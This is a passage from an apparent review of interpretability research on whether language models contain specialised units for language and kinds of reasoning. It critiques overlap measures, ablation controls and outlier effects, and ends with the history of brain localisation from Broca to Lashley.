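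- **Language (8 tasks):** mostly agreement, such as choosing "men" after "these" and "man" after "this".
- **Formal reasoning (20 tasks):** nine in arithmetic, four in logic, and seven that involve predicting the output of short Python programs or handling lists of numbers.
- **Physical reasoning (9 tasks):** for example, whether an object floats or sinks, or which of two things is easier to stack.
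- **Social reasoning (9 tasks):** what someone feels, believes or wants, and whether an action is acceptable.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks in a brain scanner, so the grouping of tasks is partly a hypothesis. They used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task. They then computed the Jaccard index between the selected sets of neurons for every pair of tasks and averaged it over six models from four families.

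Two tasks from the same domain had an average index of 12.9%, and two tasks from different domains had an average of 3.0%. For lists of 2,000 neurons, this means that tasks from the same domain share about 460 neurons and tasks from different domains share about 120. Two random lists would share about two. The domains are therefore distinct, with about 94% of each list missing from a typical list in another domain, but the overlap between domains is still about 60 times what chance would produce. By the previous calculation, shared depth cannot explain this excess unless nearly all the neurons lie in one or two layers, so some neurons must serve tasks in several domains.

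Han and colleagues test significance by shuffling the domain labels of the tasks. A p-value below 0.0001 therefore means that tasks overlap more within the chosen domains than within arbitrary groupings of the same tasks. They do not compare their lists with random ones, so the p-value does not show whether 3.0% is high or low.

The averages also hide differences between domains.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Ratio |
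|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 9.9 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 4.6 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 2.7 |

Formal reasoning's 20 tasks form 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs, so the 12.9% figure mostly describes arithmetic, logic and code. Language is the most distinct domain. Without the pairs that include a language task, average overlap is about 4.4% between the three reasoning domains and about 13% within them, a threefold difference instead of a fourfold one.

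The prompts may account for some of the sharing. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, two solved examples followed by a third case to label, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. A neuron that helps the model copy the format of the examples could appear on all ten lists, which would raise the overlap both within physical reasoning and between physical and social reasoning. In logic, three of the four tasks change the correct answer by replacing "Which is right?" with "Which is wrong?", so a neuron that only responds to this word would count as a logic neuron three times.

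Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks from the bottom up. They linked each task to the five tasks with which it shared the most neurons, then used a clustering algorithm to merge similar tasks step by step until four groups remained. These groups matched the four domains well, with the adjusted Rand index of 0.78 mentioned earlier. Because the researchers chose the number of groups in advance, the match supports the boundaries between the domains but doesn't show that four is the most natural number.

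The results were similar across the six models. Overlap within domains ranged from 11.1% in Mistral-Small-24B to 14.2% in Qwen2.5-72B, and overlap between domains ranged from 2.3% to 3.5%. Pairs of tasks that shared many neurons in one model tended to do so in the others, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.70. Model size, which ranged from 24 to 123 billion parameters, made no obvious difference.

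### The same depths, apart from early language neurons

Han and colleagues compared models with 40 to 88 layers by expressing depth as a percentage, and averaged the neuron counts over the six models. Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, but most neurons in those layers belonged to only one domain. A researcher who saw only the depth profiles might therefore wrongly conclude that formal, physical and social reasoning use the same neurons.

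Language was the exception, as it also had many neurons in the early layers. Han and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which the model starts parsing the text early and the reasoning systems then work on the result.

The position of the cue word offers a simpler explanation. Attribution patching at the last token can miss early neurons when both versions of a prompt end in the same word (see the previous section). A sum typically ends with an equals sign in both versions, whereas in several language tasks the last word differs, as with "Some customers know these" and "Some customers know this". The method would then find early neurons for language and none for reasoning, even if the model processed all its prompts in the same order. Tasks in which neutral words follow the cue would help decide between the two explanations. One of the agreement tasks already puts an adjective between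 the determiner and the noun, so its depth profile would be worth plotting separately.

The depth chart also uses a logarithmic scale, so a layer with a tenth as many neurons as the peak layer still looks well filled. Like most of the profiles in the previous section, the chart has no null model.

### Switching off another task's neurons

Two lists can differ even if their neurons do the same job, for instance if a model has several interchangeable neurons and the ranking picks different ones each time. Han and colleagues therefore tested whether the neurons for one task matter for another. They took the list for a source task, ran the model on a target task, and set the listed neurons to the values they would have on the alternative version of the target problem. If the target was "86 + 15", they used the neurons' values for "86 + 16". They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different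 tasks, leaving out each task's own neurons, where a drop would be almost guaranteed.

Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the source and target tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. A model-by-model breakdown in the supplement gives 23.5 and 2.7 points. The difference probably comes from the order of averaging, because the models did not all pass the same tasks (OLMo-2-32B passed 35 of the 46, and Qwen2.5-72B passed all of them). Every list in a given model contains the same number of neurons, so the comparison between domains controls for how many were switched off.

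This table shows the points of accuracy lost in each domain.

| Domain | Own neurons switched off, own tasks | Own neurons switched off, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons switched off, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning again dominates the overall average. Counting the four domains equally would reduce the 25.9 points to about 19.

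The evidence for social reasoning is the weakest. Switching off social neurons lowered performance on social tasks by 7.9 points, about twice as much as switching off neurons from other domains, and neither comparison for this domain reached significance (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The main text describes the asymmetry as holding in each domain, which is true of the direction of the effect. The nine social tasks range from recognising joy to judging whether someone may open a sibling's parcel, so they may well draw on several mechanisms.

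The size of the drops depends on the replacement values. Values from the alternative problem push the model towards the wrong answer, so the drop in accuracy reflects that push as well as the loss of the neurons' normal contribution. When Han and colleagues repeated the test in Qwen2.5-32B with average values, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. With zeros, the drops were 6.2 and 3.7 points. Effects between domains also shrank, mostly to below one point, so the domains remain separable. But the model can do most of its physical reasoning without the neurons identified for any one physical task.

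In one open-ended example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model described the physics correctly but made grammatical mistakes when they set its language neurons to zero, whereas it wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions when they did the same to its physical-reasoning neurons. They switched off the top 5% of neurons, about 88,000, rather than the usual 0.1%, because the smaller change would have been hard to see in a single answer.

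### How far the separation depends on the cut-off

At that wider cut-off, the domains are much less distinct. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them falls from 5.4 for the top 0.05% of neurons to 1.4 for the top 5%. The effects of ablation also become less specific to each domain. In Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains counted equally, switching off the top 0.05% lowered scores by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points in other domains. Switching off the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of only 2.6.

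The overlap ratio falls partly for arithmetical reasons, as the section on random units explained, but the ablation figures do not have this problem. They suggest that a small core of neurons is fairly specific to one domain, while the many neurons that contribute less serve several. Whether a model counts as "modular" then depends on how many of its neurons one includes. If each task's list contains 0.1% of the MLP neurons, the lists for all 46 tasks together cover at most 4.6%, and less in practice because they overlap. The study therefore provides evidence about the most influential neurons for these tasks, but leaves open how functions are divided among the great majority of neurons.

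### Topic, wording and ability

Physical problems mention objects and materials while social problems mention people and feelings, so the separate neurons might reflect differences in topic rather than in kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues compared the tasks' prompts by shared vocabulary, two kinds of word vector and sentence meaning, and none of these recovered the four domains as well as neuron overlap did. Sentence meaning came closest and also reduced the domain effect in the regression the most, so topic seems to explain some of the pattern, but not all.

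Han and colleagues also answer this objection with GPT-2, their control model. GPT-2 can distinguish words about emotions from words about materials, so if topic alone separated the neurons, it should show the same four groups. It separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but hardly separated those three from each other. This matches its abilities, since it answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time for language, but only 3%, 5% and 9% of the time for formal, physical and social reasoning problems. Those three rates are well below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions.

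GPT-2 is an imperfect control for a model hundreds of times larger. It has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is a list of about 37, compared with at least 1,311 in the large models. A single shared neuron changes the Jaccard index of two GPT-2 lists by more than a percentage point. The resulting noise makes any grouping harder to detect and lowers standardised measures such as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the values. Cohen's d was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in each large model. A better control would be one of the large models early in training, when it has the same number of neurons but cannot yet solve the problems.

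### Separation inside grammar

The language tasks in this study share neurons, which suggests a common language system, but most of these tasks are similar. At least five of the eight test some form of agreement, and a sixth asks for the singular or plural of an invented noun. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested a much wider range of grammar, covering 67 English constructions in 12 categories, in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their figures are not directly comparable with those for MLP neurons because they used a localizer on the residual stream, kept the top 1% of units, and reported overlap as a percentage of one set, where chance is 1%.

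Low overlap between constructions is informative here because the lists of units are reliable. Two halves of the material for one construction gave lists that shared 63–95% of their units, against 1.03% with shuffled labels. Noisy lists can make two tasks look separate even when they use the same units. If repeating the localizer for one construction had reproduced only 20% of its list, an overlap of 15% between two constructions would have meant that they used nearly the same units.

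Most of the categories that linguists use turned out to have little unity. Constructions in the same category shared more units on average than constructions in different ones (p = 0.03), but three kinds of agreement produced most of the difference:

| Category | Within the category | With other kinds of agreement | With the rest of grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these men") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
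| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("Katherine … herself") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Constructions with quantifiers shared only 2.1% of their units with one another, and those with irregular word forms shared fewer units among themselves (4.3%) than with other categories (5.7%). But two tests of determiner-noun agreement, which differ only in whether the ungrammatical version changes the noun or the determiner, shared 86% of their units, about the same overlap as between two halves of the same material. No unit in any model was on all 67 lists, and the most general one, in Gemma, was on 52.

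Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that these models have no general syntax units but do treat agreement as a category. The 9.9% overlap among the language tasks of Han and colleagues may therefore reflect neurons shared by agreement tasks more than neurons shared by language tasks in general. A set with fewer agreement tasks and more tasks on questions, relative clauses and word meanings would be a harder test of whether there is a single language system.

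When Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested other languages in Gemma, the pattern held only partly. In Russian, different kinds of agreement shared 22–26% of their units with one another, compared with 16–19% for agreement and other grammar. In Chinese, tests of number agreement in pronouns shared 31.8% of their units, but the different kinds of agreement shared only 0.5–2.5% with one another, no more than some of them shared with unrelated constructions. Kryvosheieva and colleagues count Chinese among the languages in which kinds of agreement overlap, but these figures give little support for that. Chinese agreement may be a different phenomenon, since it includes matching a noun with the right classifier, a word chosen according to features such as an object's shape or whether it is alive.

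Units for agreement also overlap between languages, by 10.0% on average for English and Russian and 2.2% for English and Chinese. Among 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement (Spearman correlation 0.46). Across 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton.

### Separation by depth

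Some of these overlaps are lower than chance. For example, an English construction that tests agreement and one that tests questions that move part of a phrase shared only 0.05% of their units, a twentieth of what two random lists would share. This could happen if the units for each construction sit at different depths. In a further search over the outputs of attention and MLP steps, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers. Units for quantifiers, "island" constraints (which forbid questions such as "What did she leave because he said?") and several other categories were concentrated in the initial layers. Pronoun agreement had units in both the initial and final layers. Very few units for any category were in the middle layers.

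If one list of units lies entirely in the first third of a model and another entirely in the last third, they cannot overlap, and the question of whether they divide up a layer's units does not arise. The domains studied by Han and colleagues are separate in a stronger sense, because their neurons are different despite being in the same layers. The agreement categories, by contrast, lie at similar depths and share units. Two lists confined to the last tenth of the layers would overlap by about 10% if each were drawn at random from those layers. The two kinds of agreement found mainly in the final layers overlap with other kinds by 22–23%, so shared depth alone is unlikely to explain the overlap.

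Activation patching, another method, supports some of these findings. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used it to study two kinds of construction. The first is the filler-gap dependency, as in "What did she buy?", where "what" is the object of "buy" but stands at the front. The second is the use of words such as "any" and "ever", which normally need a negation or a question. The paper found that different filler-gap constructions share one localised mechanism in the early to middle layers, but it found no unified mechanism for the second kind. Kryvosheieva and colleagues likewise found filler-gap units towards the start of the models. Their overlap figures show a similar but less pronounced difference, with filler-gap constructions sharing 13.2% of their units with one another and constructions with "any" or "ever" sharing 6.8%.

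### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues tested a broader division, between formal linguistic tasks, such as grammar and word forms, and functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. They compared circuits, the sets of connections that suffice for a task, for ten tasks in five models. Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, as one would expect if the two kinds of task used different mechanisms. But the circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little, so the models did not appear to have a single network for formal language.

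A second test gave clearer support for a division between formal and functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues ran a model with only the circuit for one task intact and measured how well it performed another task, which they call cross-task faithfulness. The two kinds of task separated on this measure, and circuits for formal tasks worked better for other formal tasks than their low overlap would suggest.

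The two results are compatible because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits have 1,000 connections each and share 150 of them, their Jaccard index is only 8%. But if those 150 account for most of the performance on both tasks, either circuit may perform the other's task reasonably well. Redundancy could have the same effect, since a circuit is one set of connections that suffices for a task, and the model may contain others. Low overlap is therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it seems, and it helps to also measure performance on one task when only the other task's units are available, and when those units are removed.

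Han and colleagues object that "functional" combines abilities that are separate in the brain, such as arithmetic and reasoning about other people. Their own results support this, since the neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning differ from one another as well as from those for language. The two studies are harder to reconcile on whether language itself is unified. Two of the eight language tasks in the later study come from the earlier one, but the earlier study compares connections in circuits of different sizes, while the later one compares equally long lists of neurons. Language may also look more unified in the later study because a large share of its eight language tasks test agreement.

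## Ablating specialised units and random units

Claims about specialisation usually rest on ablation, because two tasks can involve different units without either set mattering much to the model. Removing enough units makes a network worse at everything, so to support a claim of specialisation, ablating the selected units has to do more harm than ablating the same number of random ones.

This kind of control predates the work on large language models. In 2021, Hod, Casper and colleagues divided the neurons of image-recognition networks into clusters, based either on the weights between neurons or on correlations in their activity. They silenced the part of a cluster that lay within one layer and compared the damage with that from silencing equally many random neurons in the same layer. They also checked whether the damage affected some image classes more than others. Even clusters based on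 weights alone contained groups of neurons that mattered more than random groups. Because the random neurons came from the same layer, a difference in depth could not explain the result. Most later studies of language models draw random units from the whole model, which is a looser control.

### Language and grammar

AlKhamissi and colleagues set the language units of 10 models to zero and ran three benchmarks: SyntaxGym (30 grammar tests), GLUE (eight sentence-understanding tasks) and BLiMP (the 67 English constructions that Kryvosheieva and colleagues later used). They repeated this with three random sets of units per model. Removing the top 0.125% of units (46 to 256, depending on the model) had a large effect on scores (Cohen's d of 0.8), while removing the same number of random units had a small one (0.1).

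The table gives the loss in percentage points. The figures for AlKhamissi and colleagues are averages of their scores over all models and benchmarks, while those for Kryvosheieva and colleagues cover seven models on BLiMP alone.

| Units removed | AlKhamissi and colleagues: selected | Random | Kryvosheieva and colleagues: selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 12.3 | 0.3 | – | – |
| 0.25% | 17.5 | 0.4 | – | – |
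| 0.5% | 25.5 | 0.8 | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 28.5 | 2.4 | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | – | – | 15.17 | 12.72 |

For language in general, the gap between removing specialised units and removing random ones is wide at every size. Without its top 1% of language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", whereas it finished the sentence normally without a random 1%. Models differ a good deal in how sensitive they are to losing units. Removing just 46 units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points, while removing 163 lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's by less than 2.

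These results do not show that the units serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that a model without its language units can't understand the question and so fails any task posed in words. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but this test could not show whether the same is true of a model.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units for each construction using half of its sentence pairs and tested the model on the other half, so quirks of the sentences used for selection could not affect the test. Removing the selected 1% of units did four to five times as much damage as removing a random 1%, averaged over four random draws. At 5%, the selected units did only about a fifth more damage than random ones, so most of the loss came from how many units were removed rather than which ones.

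Two models account for more than half of the effect at 1%. Gemma-3-4B lost 20.91 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.72, while the other five lost 3.9 on average. DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost only 0.76 points, less than the average loss from removing random units. There was no clear link between how consistently the localizer picked out a construction's units and how much harm their removal did (r = 0.16, p = 0.18), so a localizer may pick the same units each time even if the model doesn't depend on them.

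The residual stream may explain why random damage grows so steeply. Setting one of its coordinates to zero after one layer erases everything earlier layers added to it, and all later layers receive the altered value. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates, a random 1% of units covers about 1,130 different coordinates across the layers, and a random 5% covers about 3,300, or four fifths of the total. A selected list of the same size probably covers fewer, because a selective coordinate tends to stay selective over several layers and so appears on the list several times. Removing equal numbers of units therefore does unequal damage, and at 5% the random control may be too harsh.

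### Hard sums and false beliefs

The difference between removing specialised units and removing random ones is much smaller outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the top 1% of units for hard sums from 10 instruction-tuned models and tested them on 4,914 four-option maths questions. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.8 when random units were removed. Some of the models had little accuracy to lose. Falcon-7B, for example, started at 24.8%, which is no better than guessing.

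The researchers expected a network for effortful thinking to matter more as questions get harder, and they report this pattern in three models, including Phi-3.5-Mini. But their figures for Phi-3.5-Mini show the reverse. It lost 14 points on the easiest questions and fewer than 5 on the hardest, where it had started only 7 points above chance.

The false-belief test used short stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another character is away. Removing the false-belief units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions by 10.8 points on average, and removing random units lowered it by 7.9. The paper classifies four models as having specialised false-belief units. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, accuracy fell by 5 points when the selected units were removed and by 35 when random units were removed. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 51% to 18% with either set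 removed, while its accuracy on true-belief questions rose from 86% to at least 97%. A model that always named the object's real location would produce this pattern, so the damage may have changed how Phi-3.5-Mini tends to answer rather than removed an ability to reason about beliefs.

A larger study, which shares two authors with the first, found no advantage for the selected units. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same two localizers, removed the top 1% of units, and compared the harm with that from removing 15 random draws of units per model, which is still too few to show significance in a single model. Removing the selected units never did significantly more harm than removing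 random ones, on either the three sets of false-belief questions or the three sets of mainly mathematical ones. On all three false-belief sets, removing the units for hard sums did more harm than removing the false-belief units.

Jamaa and colleagues also removed the bottom 1% of units, which they describe as the least active. On the text-only maths questions, this did significantly more harm than removing either the top units or random ones. But the bottom units have the lowest t-values, including negative ones, whereas an inactive unit would have a t near zero. A unit with a t of −9 responds reliably more to easy sums than to hard ones, so it may well be involved in arithmetic. Their formula also compares raw values instead of absolute ones, so a unit that averages −5 on hard sums and −1 on easy ones would rank near the bottom, although its response to hard sums is five times as large.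 The damage from removing bottom units is therefore weaker evidence against the localizers than it seems, but the comparison between top and random units does not have this problem.

The null result has several possible explanations. With only ten stories per condition, chance probably determines much of the false-belief list, so the list may miss some specialised units. The tests compare averages over 11 models, or just 5 for the questions with images, and could easily miss a modest difference. The models also had to answer by producing a letter, so damage to their ability to follow this format would count as damage to reasoning. Han and colleagues, who chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, did find harm specific to formal reasoning. The result of Jamaa and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence against these two localizers than against specialised units in general.

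### Simulated aphasia

Other researchers have damaged models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language abilities after a stroke or other brain injury. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, gave the pictures from a standard naming test to LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text. They damaged one of its 40 layers at a time by adding random noise to the weights of between 10% and 100% of the layer's 5,120 units. They sorted its answers into seven categories, such as correct names, related words ("corn" for peas) and invented words. For each of 278 people with aphasia, they searched for a layer, a share of units and a noise level that reproduced the person's mix of answers.

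In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues damaged randomly chosen units. As a control, they damaged an equal number of the units that a localizer had ranked highest during the naming task. Localized damage reproduced at least six of the seven categories for 58.3% of patients, compared with 59.4% for random damage. The best settings were the same for both kinds of damage in 264 of the 278 patients, which suggests that the two were also about equally strong.

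However, the two sets of units often overlapped heavily. If a setting damages 60% of a layer, a random set contains on average 60% of the localized units, and at 100% the two sets are the same. The localizer also selected units that respond differently to different pictures, rather than units that respond more to naming than to another task. So the study shows that broad damage to a layer can reproduce these error patterns whichever units it hits, but it hardly tests whether a small set of naming units exists.

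Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report evidence in the other direction in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They studied OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model. They trained copies of both on transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is typically halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but makes little sense. During this training, they scored each component (an expert in OLMoE or a group of MLP neurons in OLMo) by adding up the size of gradient times weight across its parameters. They then replaced the weights of the highest-scoring components in the original models with random values and ran a text-only version of a clinical aphasia test scored from 0 to 100.

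In both models, overwriting the targeted components lowered the score more than overwriting equally many random ones, and the gap was clearest at the largest damage size, 2%. In OLMo, damage aimed at Broca's aphasia and damage aimed at Wernicke's aphasia led to similarly low scores. In OLMoE, the damage aimed at Wernicke's aphasia lowered the score faster.

The selection may favour components that matter for any text. OLMoE sends each token to 8 of the 64 experts in a layer, and an expert that handles more tokens generally builds up a higher score. Removing the 20 most used of its 1,024 experts would probably do more harm than removing 20 at random, even if none had a special connection with aphasia. Wang and colleagues could test this by training another copy on transcripts of healthy speakers and overwriting the experts that score highest there.

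### Outlier units

Hanna and colleagues suggest that the damage from ablating language units could occur without a language network. They suspect that the localizer picked outlier units, which have unusually large values. If so, setting them to zero would push the model's activity outside its normal range and harm the model for reasons unrelated to language.

Layer normalisation is one way this could happen. Before an attention or MLP step, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, typically the root mean square. Suppose 4,086 coordinates have a magnitude of 1 and ten outliers have a magnitude of 20. The root mean square is then

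√((4,086 × 1² + 10 × 20²) / 4,096) ≈ 1.4

Setting the ten outliers to zero reduces it to about 1.0, so all the other coordinates are about 40% too large when they enter the next step. This would disturb every later layer, whatever information the outliers carried.

Several results suggest that some models contain a few unusually important units. For example, Gemma-2B collapsed after losing 46 units. It also lost 9.5 points when a random 1% of its units were removed, but less than 1 point when a random 0.5% were removed. None of the other nine models lost more than 3 points from a random 1%. Chance could explain this, since a random draw may or may not include an important unit. If one vital coordinate runs through all 18 layers, a random 1% of units has a 17% chance of including it in at least one layer, and the chance that at least one of three draws does so is 42%. Qwen2.5-3B's heavy losses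 from random units could have a similar cause.

Yang and colleagues found that the choice of random units mattered much more when they set weights to zero than when they added noise. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, adding noise closely matched 74 to 81 of them, depending on the random seed, and zeroing matched 48 to 81. This evidence is only suggestive, because a way of silencing units that is nearly equivalent to zeroing gave a narrower range of 60 to 76.

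As explained earlier, the use of t-values and the sham contrast results answer the simplest version of the objection, but the localizers could still select units that have very large values and also happen to track grammar.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also repeated their ablations with mean values instead of zeros. Ablating the selected units then lowered performance by 7.88 points and ablating random units lowered it by 5.82, a much smaller gap than with zeros. But they describe the mean as a single average over all units in all layers, rather than each unit's own average. In five of the seven models, this average was almost exactly zero, so an outlier with a usual value of 20 would still drop to about zero, and the second experiment essentially repeats the first. The losses for the different constructions in these models correlated at 0.988 or higher with those from zeroing. The extra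 damage from ablating random units therefore probably comes mostly from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma-3-4B.

Replacing each unit's value with its average would be a better test, since an outlier would keep its usual size. Hanna and colleagues point out that even this can produce unnatural activity, because a unit that is always either 0 or 10 may have an average of 5, a value it never takes. They prefer counterfactual ablation, which replaces a unit's value with the value it has on a different input. If an outlier is about 20 on both inputs, it stays at about 20, so replacing it does almost no harm.

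When Han and colleagues ablated neurons using counterfactual values, performance fell far more in the domain the neurons were chosen for than in other domains. Outliers of general importance could not easily explain this difference. However, the study tested MLP neurons chosen by attribution patching, so its result does not rule out that explanation for the residual-stream units that localizers select. Replacing the activations of the language localizer's units with their values on strings of non-words, rather than with zeros, would directly test whether these units are such outliers.

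### Better controls

Drawing random units from the whole model controls only for the number of units. The selected units may also be larger, more variable, at more sensitive depths or repeated over more layers than typical units, and any of these differences could explain why ablating them does more harm. Depth can make a large difference. Yang and colleagues found that, averaged over all their noise settings, LLaVA named 20.2% of pictures correctly with damage to its first layer and 71.9% with damage to its last.

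A stricter control would match the selected units for activity and layer. For the residual stream, it should also match runs of the same coordinate across layers. If coordinate 700 is on the list for layers 10 to 32, the control should remove another coordinate from layers 10 to 32 rather than 23 scattered units, so that both ablations damage the same number of coordinates. If an extreme outlier has no match of similar size, the researcher can leave it out of the ablation and check whether the effect remains.

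Matching doesn't show whether the harm is specific to one function, so the experiment also needs a second task. One can calculate

specific harm = (S₁ − C₁) − (S₂ − C₂)

where S is the loss from the selected units, C the loss from the matched controls, and the numbers mark the target task and the other task. Suppose the selected grammar units cost 20 points on grammar and 18 on sums, while matched units cost 5 and 4. The specific harm is 15 − 14, or 1 point, although a comparison on grammar alone would have shown an impressive gap of 15. If the selected units cost only 6 points on sums, the specific harm would be 13 points. The two tasks should start at similar distances from chance, since a model that is already guessing on sums has nothing left to lose.

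Ablating a third set of units, selected with a different contrast, would make the test more demanding. Kryvosheieva and colleagues have already identified suitable units, which respond when one noun or verb replaces another without breaking the grammar. If ablating these units harmed grammar judgements as much as ablating the agreement units did, the damage would not be specific to agreement.

None of the studies described here combines all these controls. There is strong evidence that the units selected for general language matter more than typical units, but it is less clear how much of the harm from ablating them comes from their role in language. For grammar, the difference between selected and random units is smaller, and the evidence rests heavily on two models. Ablating the units selected for hard sums or false beliefs has not been shown to be reliably more harmful than ablating random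 units.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Even in a well-controlled experiment, harm from removing a set of units does not show that the function is confined to those units. Suppose a model's answer depends on the product of two signals, A and B, which come from different sets of units. Setting either signal to zero ruins the answer, so a researcher who tested only A could wrongly conclude that the whole function is located in the units that produce A.

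Average damage more than doubled when AlKhamissi and colleagues widened the set of ablated language units from the top 0.125% to the top 1% of the model's units, which suggests that the language system extends beyond the highest-ranked units. Removing random sets of units caused only small losses, but this does not show that the rest of the model is uninvolved, because removing a random 1% leaves 99% of any widely spread mechanism in place.

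Hanna and colleagues therefore require a circuit to reproduce the behaviour when everything outside it receives activity from a contrasting input. They measure this as

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the intact model's score on the task, m₀ its score when every component receives the contrasting activity, and m_C its score when only the circuit keeps its normal activity. If the three scores are 4, −3 and 3 respectively, F is 6/7, or 0.86. They look for the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85. A set of units whose removal destroys an ability could still score close to zero on this measure if the ability also needs many other units.

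Low damage is no proof of irrelevance either, given self-repair and the backup paths that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts.

### Where to edit a model

In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether finding the components that matter for a fact shows where to change it in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They first used causal tracing, the method behind the 2022 claim that middle-layer MLPs store facts. It adds noise to the name of the subject, restores normal activity at one place in the model, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. They then edited the MLP weights in a single layer to make the model give a different answer.

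Whether an edit succeeded depended strongly on which layer was changed. Once the layer was known, the causal tracing result for the fact being edited added almost nothing to predictions of success.

The residual stream helps explain why an edit can work in a layer other than the one tracing identifies as the source of the original answer. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a later layer can override an answer that came from earlier ones. For example, if early layers raise the score for "Paris" 6 points above that for "Rome", an edit that makes a later layer add 9 points to "Rome" reverses the answer, even if that layer had played no part in recalling the original fact.

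A successful edit is weak evidence about where a model stores something. Wang and Veitch showed this in 2025 by searching for the best possible edit at a given set of attention heads. In their example, edits at randomly chosen heads could change the model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model. An experimenter who had edited only the heads chosen by a localization method might have taken the success as confirmation that the method had found the right place.

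The location of an edit may still affect how well it lasts. In 2024, Guo, Syed and colleagues compared ways of choosing which components to train when making a model forget or change a fact. Changes to the components that look up facts about a subject held up better than changes to components chosen by their measured effect on the output when the researchers rephrased the questions or tried to retrain the model on the lost information.

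## Localised areas and distributed networks in the brain

Neuroscientists were comparing the effects of damage to different parts of the brain long before anyone ablated units in a language model, and they have argued for nearly two centuries about what such comparisons show. Part of the trouble is that a "localised" or "distributed" function can mean several things:

- The function occupies one brain area, a continuous patch of cortex (the folded sheet that forms the brain's outer layer).
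- It occupies a brain network, a set of areas that are often far apart but active together.
- A pattern of activity carries it, across areas that also serve other functions.
- Nearly the whole brain takes part in it.

Different functions may fit different descriptions. A single function can even fit several, depending on whether a researcher asks which tissue responds, which carries information or which is necessary for the function.

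### Broca's patients and Lashley's rats

The Viennese physician Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828) proposed that the mind consists of distinct faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. *Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) lists the French surgeon Paul Broca among those who supported localisation in the dispute that followed, and Pierre Flourens and Karl Lashley among those who opposed it.

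Broca's best-known patient, Louis Leborgne, could say little except "tan", although he seemed to understand much of what he heard. When Leborgne died in 1861, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. Similar damage in other patients persuaded Broca that this part of the brain produces speech. But damage from strokes and infections does not follow the borders between brain areas. When Dronkers and colleagues scanned Leborgne's preserved brain in 2007, they found that the damage ran deep into the fibres that connect distant regions, so damage to the surface area Broca described may not have caused the loss of speech.

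Lashley removed different parts of the cortex from rats and tested how well the animals performed. According to *From Action to Cognition*, a review of this history, he concluded that the drop in performance depended on how much cortex he had removed, not on which part. He thought the remaining parts were "all equally capable of performing the functions of the whole", a property he called equipotentiality.

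Lashley's choice of task may explain much of this result. He relied heavily on mazes, which a rat can learn by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements. Suppose four areas each supply one of these cues, and the rat makes five more errors for each cue it loses. Removing any one area then adds five errors and removing any two adds ten, so location seems irrelevant even though each area has its own function. A task that depended on a single cue would have shown the difference between the areas.

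Neuroscientists came to agree that basic sensory and motor functions have specialised regions, but they continued to disagree about whether the same is true of language, reasoning and other higher abilities.

### The face area

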